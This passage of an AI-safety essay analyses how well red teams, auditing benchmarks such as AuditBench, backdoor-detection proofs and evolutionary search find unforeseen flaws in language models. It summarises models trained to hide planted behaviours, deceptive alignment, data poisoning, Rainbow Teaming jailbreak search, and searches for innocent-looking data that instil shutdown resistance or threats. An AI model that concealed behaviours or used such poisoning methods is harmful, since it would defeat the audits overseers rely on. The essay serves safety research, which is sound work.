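Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this should be expected, even with no contact at all between programmers. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programmers who might do the job whose programs would fail on input $x$. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both fail on that input is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

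$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term, $(E[\theta])^2$, is the product of the two average failure rates, as if failures were independent. The variance is the correction, which is never negative and is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard.

The same model applies to red teams if $x$ is a kind of flaw and "failing" means that a team leaves it off its list. Suppose there are 100 kinds of flaw, 50 obvious and 50 obscure. Each team lists any given obvious kind with probability 0.9 and any given obscure kind with probability 0.1. On average, a team lists 45 obvious kinds and 5 obscure ones, and misses the other 50.

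If a second team's misses had nothing to do with the first team's, the two would both miss half of a half, or 25 kinds. In fact they both miss

$$50 \times 0.1^2 + 50 \times 0.9^2 = 0.5 + 40.5 = 41.$$

In the formula, the average probability of a miss is 0.5 and its variance is 0.16, so the probability that both teams miss is $0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41$. Although the teams have not talked to each other or copied anything, a kind of flaw that one team misses is probably obscure, so the other team has probably missed it too. The second team misses 82% of the kinds that the first team missed, compared with half of all kinds.

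Adding more teams helps, though much more slowly than independence would suggest:

| Number of teams | Kinds missed by all, if misses were independent | Kinds missed by all in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 41 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 36.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 17.4 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 6.1 |

If the teams' misses were independent, seven teams would be enough to bring the expected number of missed kinds of flaw below one. In the example, it takes 38 teams. A kind of flaw that every team has zero probability of thinking of will be missed however many teams there are.

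The formula $c + (1-c)\,m^k$ treated some flaws as invisible to everybody and all others as equally easy to miss. Eckhardt and Lee's model also allows for everything in between. In the example no kind of flaw is invisible, so $c$ is zero, yet ten teams still miss about 17 kinds. A community can therefore keep overlooking a flaw for a long time even if it isn't invisible to everybody.

All the probabilities in the example are invented, and nobody has measured how unevenly red teams think of flaws. I expect the real spread to be wide, since almost any team would list flattery but hardly any would have listed a fondness for goblins. How damaging the spread is also depends on the average. In their own worked example, Littlewood and colleagues suppose that one program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on 0.0034% of demands. Because a few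 demands are much harder than the rest, both fail on 0.37%, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

Using more than one red team may still help. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs into voting groups of three, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs. Red teams also have an easier task than voting programs, since a flaw can be included in the test even if only one team thinks of it.

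### What the overlap between two lists can and can't tell

The ecologists' method for counting fish, known as *capture–recapture*, can also be applied to red teams' lists. If one team lists $n_1$ kinds, another lists $n_2$, and $b$ kinds are on both lists, the estimate of the total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{b}.$$

In the example, each team lists 50 kinds, and on average $50 \times 0.9^2 + 50 \times 0.1^2 = 41$ of them are on both lists. The estimate is therefore $2500/41$, or about 61, but the true total is 100.

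The estimate of how many kinds are missing would be even further off. The two teams have listed 59 different kinds between them, so the estimated total would imply that only about two are missing, when the actual number is 41.

If a developer hires a second red team and it returns mostly the same ideas as the first, there may be few other kinds of flaw to find, or the two teams may think alike. The developer can't tell which from the two lists alone, so the overlap should give little reassurance.

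Comparing more lists makes it clearer whether kinds of flaw are missing. With ten teams in the example, about 19 kinds would appear on exactly one list, while the obvious flaws would appear on nearly every list. Having so many kinds that only one team thought of is a sign that further kinds are missing. But however many lists there are, their overlaps can't reveal a kind of flaw that no team has any chance of thinking of.

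### Making the teams differ

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, ask what happens if the teams use different methods, so that each has its own pattern of difficulty. For teams A and B the chance of a double miss becomes

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

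A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the flaws that are hard for team A tend to be easy for team B, the pair does better than two teams whose misses are independent.

The gain from pairing teams with different weaknesses can be large. Suppose each team still finds 50 of the 100 kinds of flaw obvious and 50 obscure. If the same 50 are obscure to both teams, they both miss 41. If the kinds obscure to one team are unrelated to those obscure to the other, they both miss 25. If each team's obscure kinds are exactly the other's obvious ones, they both miss only 9. Each team still lists 50 kinds on average in all three cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the choice of partner.

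So a developer should look for a red team that finds different things obvious, which is a separate requirement from having no contact with the auditors. People from other professions are good candidates. A fraud investigator, a primary-school teacher and a psychiatric nurse have learned to notice behaviour that a machine-learning researcher might miss. They may need engineers to turn their ideas into working model organisms, but they can say what would worry them without knowing how to train a model.

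There is little evidence that mixing backgrounds works. Knight and Leveson's students had degrees in different fields, yet their programs still shared faults, which is a reason for caution about relying on mixed backgrounds. But the experiment is a weak test of the idea, because all the students had also taken courses in mathematics and computer science, and the task drew on that shared training. A biologist who has learned to program may make the same mistakes about angles as other programmers but still notice different things in a conversation with a patient.

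Another way to make teams differ is to give them different information. Aircraft designers do something similar when they fit instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles, so that a single cause is less likely to disrupt them all. Littlewood and colleagues say that this sort of diversity is widespread in engineering. One red team might read user complaints, another the training data, and a third might only talk to models. User complaints helped lead OpenAI to its goblins, and a team would not have learned of those complaints by reading about deception. I know of no auditing game that has tried this approach and counted the new kinds of flaw.

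The brief that the teams receive may matter more than who is on them. Even if the organisers of the sandbagging game had hired a fraud investigator and a nurse, the rules would still have required them to produce sandbaggers. A freer brief would let each team plant any flaw it would not want in a model people use.

Studies of programming disagree about how much a shared specification contributes to the faults that separately written programs have in common. Knight and Leveson blamed none of the common faults they found on the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to clean up. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They found 429 shared failures, where independence would give about 115, and traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the same specification. The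 blogger behind Shape of Code knows of no published study that settles how much a common specification contributes.

Giving each red team the same list of worries in a different style is unlikely to be enough to make them think of different flaws. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis, in which programmers worked from specifications in three different languages. The same person had written all three, so they differed only in form, and the experiment still found 21 related faults.

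Red teams have an advantage here over programmers. Programmers writing versions of the same program need a shared description of its job, because every version must do that job. Red teams can plant different flaws, so they could work without a shared list. They would still need rules about safety and what counts as a successful plant, but these need not specify the flaw.

Keeping people apart also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, which was an important protection against mistakes in the requirements. A red team that knows nothing about the audit could likewise waste its effort on a flaw that the training fails to instil, or one that any user would notice right away.

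Taylor and Bloom's remark about communication suggests a compromise. Teams could write their lists separately, so that nobody's first idea influences the others, and then compare them before building anything. In the running example, only 10% of the kinds on any one team's list are obscure. If two teams set aside every kind that appears on both lists, about 18 kinds remain, and half of them are obscure. Comparing lists adds no new ideas, but a test built from those 18 kinds would have five times the share of obscure flaws that either team's full list has.

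Obscure flaws are not necessarily important, so a test should also include some obvious kinds. It would be cheap to collect lists of flaws from ten teams with different professions and count how many ideas appear only once. Most of the expense of an auditing game comes from training the models and paying people to investigate them, and this comparison requires neither.

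## Does designing flaws to defeat the detector yield new kinds?

A developer can show a red team the audit method and ask for flaws that the method misses, instead of looking for people who think differently. The red team then needs no unusual background, because it can see where the auditor looks and plant flaws elsewhere.

A team trying to defeat a detector can succeed by making a familiar kind of flaw harder to detect or by finding a new kind. Someone trying to beat a smoke alarm, for instance, can light a smaller fire or release carbon monoxide, which the alarm doesn't sense. The alarm stays silent either way. Likewise, a fall in an auditor's score doesn't show whether the team has found a new kind of flaw. In the sandbagging game, for example, the red team won with the same flaw that the auditors were looking for.

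### The same 14 behaviours, harder to find

AuditBench varies how hard the behaviours are to detect but keeps the list of behaviours fixed. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train models not to confess. The milder method trains the model on replies that don't admit the behaviour, and the stricter one, KTO, also penalises replies that admit it.

Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models to audit, which had learned from invented documents and received the milder training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stricter training. On the hardest models, the auditor did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

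The two groups differ in how they learned the behaviour as well as in the training against confession, so the fall of 29 points can't be attributed to either alone. With the best tool, success on the document-trained models fell only from 86.6% to 82.6% under the stricter training. On the others, the stricter training removed most of the tool's modest benefit. The two factors also interact. Every document-trained model confessed often before any training against it, but most of the others did not, so that training had less to suppress in them.

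An auditor that copes with the hardest group has shown that it can find well-hidden versions of 14 known behaviours, but it has not been tested on any others. The extra models vary how a behaviour arises, but the researchers chose all the ways it could arise. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on several training methods, since a benchmark built on one could inspire false confidence. That is good advice about difficulty, but it does not widen the range of behaviours tested.

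Difficulty also depends on the auditor's tools. One tool in AuditBench adds a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern, to the model's internal activity to push its answers towards honesty. It lowered the auditor's overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. A few months later, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) described a redesigned version that found the behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs on the document-trained models, including those with the stricter training. The original tool had managed 35% to 39% on the same models. The trial covered only these models, which were already the easier half of the benchmark. The redesigned tool made their flaws much easier to find, but it did not change whether those flaws were on the designers' list.

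### When hiding a flaw changes it

Training a model to be harder to audit can also change its planted flaw unintentionally. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) studied whether a second model trained on an AuditBench model's outputs would reveal the first model's secret. They also noticed that the document-trained models with the stricter training behaved strangely on ordinary requests. When a user asked for an edit to a sentence about restaurant prices, the Animal Welfare model added a suggestion to look into the restaurant's ingredient sourcing. Another model, whose planted flaw is scepticism about AI regulation, answered a question about a 2016 film and went on to discuss congressional hearings and capitalist AI systems.

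The stricter training may also have left the models less able to report their own behaviour. Prasanna and colleagues used a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. When they started the model on a confession, the tool named the planted behaviour 32% to 41% of the time in models with the milder training, but only 5% to 6% of the time in models with the stricter training. If the stricter training did reduce this ability, those models fail to report the behaviour more because they don't recognise it than because they are hiding it. That would matter for the benchmark, because its designers added the training to imitate models that conceal something. Prasanna and colleagues favour this explanation but are not sure, since a stronger tendency to conceal could also account for part of what they saw.

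The remark about ingredients is arguably an unforeseen behaviour, though a small one. The planted behaviour was withholding information from users who might harm animals, and an auditor checking for that would have no reason to ask for help with a restaurant review. But the remark was a by-product of the training that AuditBench's answer key does not mention, and the red team did not get it by outwitting the auditor.

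### Writing faults that the tests miss

Software engineers have tried the other option, asking for faults that the tests do not cover. They measure how good a set of tests is by making *mutants*, copies of a program with one deliberate fault each, and counting how many the tests catch. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, had five language models write mutants for two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem came with a correct program and a few tests, 7.7 on average in HumanEval and three in MBPP. The model had one attempt per problem to write a subtle fault that would pass all the tests, and it could read the tests in only one of two conditions.

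The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 144 of the 164 HumanEval problems (88%) when it could read the tests and on 20 (12%) when it could not. On MBPP, it succeeded on 299 of 378 problems (79%) with the tests and 87 (23%) without. Weaker models also gained from reading the tests, but by less. GPT 4.1 Mini rose from 5.5% to 31.7% on HumanEval. Without the tests, the models mostly wrote faults that the existing tests caught.

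The successful faults were about equally subtle in both conditions. Kiele and colleagues measured subtlety by counting how many tests each fault failed in a much larger set for the same problems. The typical successful fault failed between 10% and 30% of the larger set when the models had access to the original tests, and a similar share when they didn't. This suggests that the models with access had moved the faults to places the original tests didn't cover. Merely making the faults subtler should have lowered the share of the larger set that they failed.

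These faults fall outside what the tests cover, but they are kinds of mistake that programmers already know. A test suite in effect lists the situations its writers thought worth checking, and these faults showed up only in situations that were not on the list. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for a count of how often one string occurs in another, and none of its tests tries an empty string. Mishandling empty input is among the most familiar mistakes in programming. The model only had to find this gap in the tests, which is easier than coming up with a mistake that nobody has made before.

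This result depends on the larger set of tests, because a changed program that passes every original test may either contain a fault those tests miss or behave exactly like the correct program. Kiele and colleagues therefore counted a changed program as a success only if it passed the original tests and failed at least one in EvalPlus, an extended suite with 80 times as many tests for HumanEval and 35 times as many for MBPP.

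EvalPlus also has gaps. Gemini wrote 65 mutants that passed both the original and the extended tests, and one of the researchers checked them by hand. Nine behaved the same as the correct program, seven exploited ambiguities in the problem description, and 49 were real bugs that EvalPlus had missed, including one involving the empty string. One person's judgement is limited evidence, but the empty-string bug is easy to verify. The people who built the larger suite had not thought to test for these bugs, but a person could recognise them once a model had written them. Ordinary software projects have no larger suite to consult, and Kiele and colleagues suggest that developers treat a surviving mutant as a hint to follow up.

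Most of the advantage seems to come from knowing what the tests check, which a model can learn indirectly. When Kiele and colleagues gave Gemini up to two more attempts and told it which test input had exposed the fault, its success rate on HumanEval without the tests rose from 12% to 84%, close to the 98% it reached with them. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the model also got another try when its mutant passed the larger suite.

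A red team could try the same thing with an audit, by reading the auditor's instructions and past transcripts before it chooses a flaw. It would have one advantage over the programmers, because it knows what it planted and can confirm with targeted conversations that the model shows the behaviour, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with 50 scenarios per model. If the auditor then reports nothing, it has missed a real flaw. But an auditor is harder to evade than three fixed tests because it chooses each question based on the last answer, so a topic it never raised in past transcripts may still come up in the next audit.

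### The fault-writer's own blind spot

Designing faults to exploit a detector's gaps only helps if the designer finds those gaps. In *Test vs Mutant*, Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two language-model agents take turns, one writing tests for a program and the other writing mutants meant to be ones the tests would miss. The researchers then ran the finished tests on versions of the program with real historical bugs that neither agent had seen.

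On 50 bugs from open-source Java projects, the tests caught 54% with the contest and 26% without it. Part of the gain came from having more rounds in which to write tests. When the test-writer learned only that some mutants had survived, and not which, its tests still caught 40%. When a rule-based tool supplied the mutants instead of the language model, the tests caught 46%. The difference between 46% and 54% is only four bugs, so the experiment is better evidence for the contest than for the language model's inventiveness.

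The weakness appeared when Chang and colleagues adapted the system to Python. The mutant-writer concentrated its faults on some lines and put none on others, including lines involved in the real bugs. Because the test-writer was guided by surviving mutants, nothing prompted it to examine the skipped lines more closely. After the researchers noticed the pattern and told the mutant-writer to cover those lines, the number of bugs caught rose from seven to eleven out of twelve. Some of that help would not be available in practice, because both agents worked from the repaired program, and in one case the useful mutant altered part of the repair itself. Still, the episode shows that when a designer adapts to the detector, the detector can come to miss what the designer overlooks, and in this case people had to find the gap.

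### A guarantee for every flaw in a class

Theorists have proposed doing without examples. If a proof shows that a detector works against every flaw in some precisely defined class, nobody has to imagine the individual flaws. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, prove a result of this kind for *backdoors*, which are changes that make a model behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. The setting is a game between an attacker and a defender, played with functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to an agreed class $\mathcal F$:

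1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and must say which.

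The defender can inspect the function it receives in full. If it also has unlimited computing time, its best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The number $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. So the defender can be nearly certain of winning if the backdoor changes a share of inputs much smaller than $1/d$, and otherwise it can't.

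The defender predicts what the function would output without a backdoor and compares this with its actual output. Suppose that $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs and uses the function's outputs on them to predict its output on the suspicious input. The sample is large enough for a good learning method to keep its prediction error to 0.5%, yet the chance that it includes any affected input is at most one in five. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual output, the defender declares a backdoor. With enough votes, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If the backdoor affected one input in a thousand, the samples would have to shrink to about 200 inputs to avoid the affected ones, which is too few to learn such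 a flexible function.

This strategy doesn't depend on what the backdoor does, so it works for every $f^*$ that obeys the rules, including those nobody has thought of. No list of planted flaws can cover as many cases.

### What people still have to choose

The rules themselves come from people. The trigger must be random because, as Christiano and colleagues explain, an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. The change must also be rare, which excludes constant flattery, one of AuditBench's behaviours, because it affects far too many inputs. This exclusion matters less than it might seem, since anyone who counts constant flattery as a flaw would notice it within a few ordinary conversations.

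The game's more serious restriction for an audit is that the defender sees the suspicious input, as a monitor would when watching a system in use. An auditor has to judge the model beforehand, without knowing which of countless inputs matters. For that task, Christiano and colleagues cite earlier work by Goldwasser and others showing that undetectable backdoors exist.

Choosing a broader class does not remove the limits. A more flexible class has a larger $d$, so the guarantee covers only rarer changes. A broader class may also have no fast defender. One exists if the class is efficiently learnable, but if the class includes every circuit of reasonable size, then under standard cryptographic assumptions no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing. For some classes between these extremes, defence is easier than learning. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no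 tests, are one example. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender need only check how many tests the tree ran before answering, because an unusually long series suggests a special exception. This check looks at how the function reached its answer, so the defender does not have to judge which answers are bad. Christiano and colleagues would like more defences of this type and say that examples are lacking.

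Their interest in backdoors comes from an analogy with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well while it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the research centre where they did the work, says the results apply to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds. When a flaw arises in ordinary training, its trigger comes from the training data and the model's design rather than from a random draw. A defender who tries to learn what the model ought to do may then repeat the process that produced the flaw, and learn the flaw as well.

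*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) instead considers attackers who install a secret trigger rule only through the labels on training examples. For the attack to work, the training procedure must learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore run the same procedure and learn any rule the attacker can install. In experiments on four language models, no set-up produced a working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

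This argument also covers rules that nobody has imagined, provided they entered through the labels, but not backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the model's weights. It also requires examples of the trigger at work. Kaneko points out that full access to a model does not supply these; in practice they come from red teaming or from investigations after something has gone wrong. The defender can reconstruct the rule behind a flaw without having foreseen it, but only after somebody has caught the model misbehaving and recognised what they saw.

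## Can a search find flaws that nobody had in mind?

A red team thinks of a flaw and then builds it. In an evolutionary search, a program produces many candidates, measures them and breeds new ones from the best, and people examine the results afterwards. Since nobody has to imagine the result in advance, search seems able to find flaws that designers would not think of. How well it works depends on what people must decide before the search starts.

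### Breeding by computer

Evolution needs copying, variation and competition, and a computer can supply all three. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, explain the method with the example of a legged robot that has to walk. It has four parts:

1. *Representation.* The program stores each candidate as data that it can copy and alter. For the robot, this might be a list of numbers that control its legs.
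2. *Variation.* The program copies candidates with small random changes, and sometimes combines parts of two.
3. *Fitness.* A formula gives each candidate a score, such as how far the robot walks before it falls.
4. *Selection.* High-scoring candidates become the parents of the next generation, the others drop out, and the cycle repeats.

A search can surprise the people who wrote its instructions, even though it follows them at every step, because with many programs the only way to learn the outcome is to run them. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories of evolution surprising them, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. In one, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program. They scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed, and the tests checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. Evolution produced a program that always returned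 an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

Lehman and colleagues say that surprises like this, where the formula rewards something its designers did not intend, are probably the most common type. The search found a loophole that people had overlooked, which is what a red team wants. But a search for flaws also needs a fitness formula, and it can exploit loopholes in that formula just as easily. The anecdotes can't show how often either happens, since the call was for surprises and the editors kept the best ones.

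### Rewarding whatever is new

The sorting search had a goal. *Novelty search* does without one. Kenneth Stanley had the idea after a picture of an alien's face, which he was breeding on a website for evolving images, unexpectedly turned into a car. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, replace fitness with a measure of how different a candidate's behaviour is from everything so far:

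$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ candidates whose behaviour is closest to that of $x$, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier novel candidates. A high $\rho$ means $x$ has few close neighbours.

Suppose the candidates are two-legged robots. At first they all fall over, and a robot scores well by falling in a new way. Once the archive contains many ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright for a while to be different, so walking appears even though nothing rewards it. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search produced robots that walked further than robots selected for distance. It also solved mazes in fewer trials than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit and so got stuck in dead ends near it.

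Novelty search could help find unforeseen flaws because it doesn't require anyone to name the behaviours in advance. But someone must still decide in what respects behaviours can differ by supplying a distance measure, which Lehman and Stanley say "must be fitted to the domain". One measure they discuss records only where a robot ends up. It treats a robot that walks to a spot and one that rolls there as behaving identically, so the search may not keep both.

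### Filling a grid

In another method, MAP-Elites, people write those respects down. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the procedure. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each feature into ranges. Each combination of ranges is one cell of a grid. The program puts some random candidates into their cells, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell, makes an altered copy of the occupant, and measures the copy's features and performance. The copy takes the matching cell if the cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the occupant. The result is the best candidate found for each combination.

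One anecdote collected by Lehman and colleagues comes from this method. A team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they evolved a wide range of gaits in simulation. The grid had six features, one for each foot, measuring the share of time that foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the cell for 0% contact on all six feet would stay empty, but the search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

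The result is a good guide to what such a search can do. Nobody had imagined elbow-walking, but the team had defined the cell that it filled. If they had chosen the robot's speed and energy use as features instead, an elbow-walker would have had no cell of its own, and the program would have kept it only if it beat every ordinary gait with the same speed and energy use.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used MAP-Elites to find prompts that make language models give unsafe answers. Their grid had ten categories of risk, such as self-harm and criminal planning, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid worked against the two Llama models they tested. The full grid shows that the search found a prompt for every combination of risk and style. It doesn't show whether the models have flaws outside those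 ten categories of risk, and the grid gains a new category only when a person thinks of one. The program also chooses a cell before it writes a prompt for it, so a prompt written for the fraud row that provoked a new kind of harm would still be archived under fraud.

### What people still decide

People fix three things in all these searches:

- *The representation* determines what can vary. A search over the settings of a robot's joints will never add a leg. Similarly, a search over prompts can only bring out flaws that a model already has, while a search over training data can give it new ones.
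- *The fitness measure* determines what counts as better.
- *The descriptor grid*, or in novelty search the distance measure, determines what counts as different.

Several researchers have tried to do without a hand-drawn grid. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Grillotti and Cully (2021) let a program work out the features by compressing a robot's raw sensor readings. In three simulated tasks, it performed about as well as searches with features chosen by hand. Not having to name the features is real progress, but people still chose the sensors, and a robot without a microphone can't discover that some gaits are noisier than others. Learned features can also carry over human assumptions. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), on evolving sounds, warns that features defined by hand may miss important relationships,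 and that classifiers can inherit biases from the labelled examples they are trained on.

Text is harder to describe than a robot's movements. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) replaced the grid with "species", groups of similar prompts that evolved side by side. In five runs, this covered more topics than a search without species. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), a larger comparison by the same researchers, tested two measures of similarity, one based on closeness of meaning and the other on whether each prompt implies the other. The same 3,139 prompts fell into different species depending on the measure. With one method of grouping, the implication measure produced a few large species that mixed unrelated topics. In the full search, the best prompts became less varied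 in every configuration, and having more species did not reliably help.

So a similarity measure can replace a grid, but people still choose the measure, and their choice has large effects. It is also much harder to tell which differences between two texts the measure ignores than to see what might be missing from a list of ten risk categories.

### A search for innocent-looking training data

Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, applied search to training data to try to mass-produce side effects like those caused by training on insecure code and old bird names. They first chose eight target behaviours for the model: encouraging self-harm, suggesting drinking and driving, threatening the user, resisting being shut down, speaking as if from the nineteenth century, losing its composure when criticised, favouring academic careers,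 and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity.

For each behaviour, they looked for datasets that met three objectives:

- *Elicitation.* Training on the data should make the behaviour more common. The researchers train a model, put 75 to 96 questions to it, and have a language model score each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour. The average has to be higher than the original model's usual score by more than chance would explain.
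- *Naturalness.* The data should look like ordinary training material. A language model compares datasets in pairs and says which looks more ordinary, and the researchers turn the results into ratings like those of chess players.
- *Surprisingness.* Someone reading the data should not expect the behaviour. In an open-ended version, a language model reads the dataset and lists up to four side effects it expects. In a multiple-choice version, three models each pick one of the eight behaviours, and the score is the share that pick wrongly.

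These objectives conflict because the easiest way to teach a behaviour is to include plain examples of it, which makes the data look odd and the result predictable.

Ye and colleagues had to design their test questions carefully even though they had chosen the behaviour in advance. They first tested for drink-driving advice by having users ask permission to drive after drinking, but found that this test gave high scores to any model that reassures people about everything. In the revised version, most of the questions are about commutes, road trips or evenings out and don't mention drinking and driving, so a model has to bring it up itself.

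### Four ways of making candidates

Each candidate dataset contained about 150 questions with answers. *Data evolution*, the closest of the four methods to the walking-robot example, repeatedly revises short written descriptions of datasets. A language model writes datasets from each description, and a program trains a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on each dataset and scores the results. Another language model then edits the better descriptions to make the next generation. Half of the original descriptions came from a model given the target behaviour, and half from a model given only an ordinary topic, such as personal finance. In an early trial, the editing model rewrote descriptions freely, and the new descriptions' scores had almost no correlation with their parents' (0.03), which made the method little better than random search. Restricting the model to small edits restored some of the link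 between parent and offspring scores.

*Dataset policy gradient* trains a language model to rewrite the answers in real training data. The rewriting model isn't told the target behaviour, but it is rewarded for each example according to how far that example pushes a second model towards that behaviour.

The other two methods use *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. In *phantom transfer*, a model is told to adopt the target trait and answers everyday questions, and filters remove any answer that hints at the trait. *Logit-linear selection* instead picks answers from an existing dataset, keeping those that become most likely when a model is told to adopt the trait.

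### What the fitness formula rewards

In data evolution, each description receives the score

$$\text{fitness} = b^{0.8} \times E^{0.2}.$$

$E$ is the elicitation score and $b$ measures how benign the data looks. Both range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the datasets written from the description. $b$ combines three ratings from a language model: how unlikely it seems that the data would cause the target behaviour, how surprising it is to learn that this was the target, and how ordinary the data looks. The lowest rating gets extra weight, so two high ratings can't easily make up for a low one.

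The exponents favour innocence heavily. Doubling $b$ raises fitness by 74%, while doubling $E$ raises it by only 15%. A dataset that looks almost perfectly innocent ($b = 0.95$) and barely changes the model ($E = 0.04$) scores 0.50, the same as one that looks fairly suspicious ($b = 0.5$) and changes the model a great deal ($E = 0.5$). Ye and colleagues chose these weights because innocence was harder to achieve. This weighting led to weak effects. Among the candidates from data evolution, the average elicitation score during the search was between 0.16 and 0.22 for five of the behaviours, and between 0.01 and 0.04 for self-harm, threats and the nineteenth-century persona.

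The formula also covers only the target behaviour and how the data looks. Suppose a dataset of cookery tips made a model answer everything in rhyme but had no effect on the target behaviour. Its elicitation score, and therefore its fitness, would be zero, so the search would drop the dataset without anyone noticing the rhymes.

### From 9,119 candidates to 6,575

A search that runs long enough against one judge will find datasets that exploit that judge's mistakes, as the sorting program exploited its tests. Ye and colleagues therefore used one cheap model, Gemma 4 31B, as the judge during data evolution, then had Claude Opus 4.8 and three versions of GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the search, assess the finished candidates. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 survived. The scores from the two judges of elicitation had a correlation of 0.96, so the search does not seem to have depended much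 on the first judge's mistakes. But the second judge read the same answers as the first, so it could catch a misread answer but could not tell whether a second round of training would produce the same behaviour.

Only 2,235 of the 6,575 datasets, about a third, came from data evolution. More than half came from phantom transfer, which makes its data in a single pass without searching. Some of the phantom transfer datasets also overlap heavily. For threats, one version of the method had only 251 answers left after filtering. Each dataset drawn from that pool uses 150 of them, so two datasets share about 90 answers on average.

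Not all 6,575 datasets are surprising, either. At this second stage, Ye and colleagues set a minimum for elicitation but none for naturalness or surprisingness, partly because they wanted a range of difficulty. All three multiple-choice models missed the target behaviour for 20% of the collection, or about 1,300 datasets. That is still many more than the roughly 90 that earlier work had reported. In the open-ended version, no guess matched the behaviour for 19% of the collection.

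Ye and colleagues later found a more serious problem. Training on ordinary data can be enough to raise some of the behaviours above their usual level, so some of the original datasets may have qualified because almost any further training would have had the same effect on a small model. For a second release, the researchers also trained 40 models on random samples of ordinary data. A dataset now has to raise a behaviour at least three standard deviations above the average of those models. That release has 6,915 datasets covering 18 behaviours.

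### Do the effects carry over to other models?

A side effect that occurred only in Qwen3 1.7B would be of limited use to a red team. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on the datasets, two from the Llama family and three larger versions of Qwen3. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% produced the target behaviour in all five. The largest model, about eight times the size of the original, showed the behaviour for 82% of the datasets. The share that worked in all five models ranged from 85% for the nineteenth-century persona to 55% for drink-driving.

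The most surprising datasets carried over less well. When the multiple-choice models had identified the behaviour correctly, 84% of datasets worked in all five models, but when none of them had, only 53% did. Surprising datasets are therefore more likely to depend on a quirk of one model. A dataset again counted as working if the model rose above its usual level, so ordinary training may account for some of the transfer. All five models are also small by current standards, and 150 examples is tiny compared with the training data for a commercial model.

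### Researchers compared with a model

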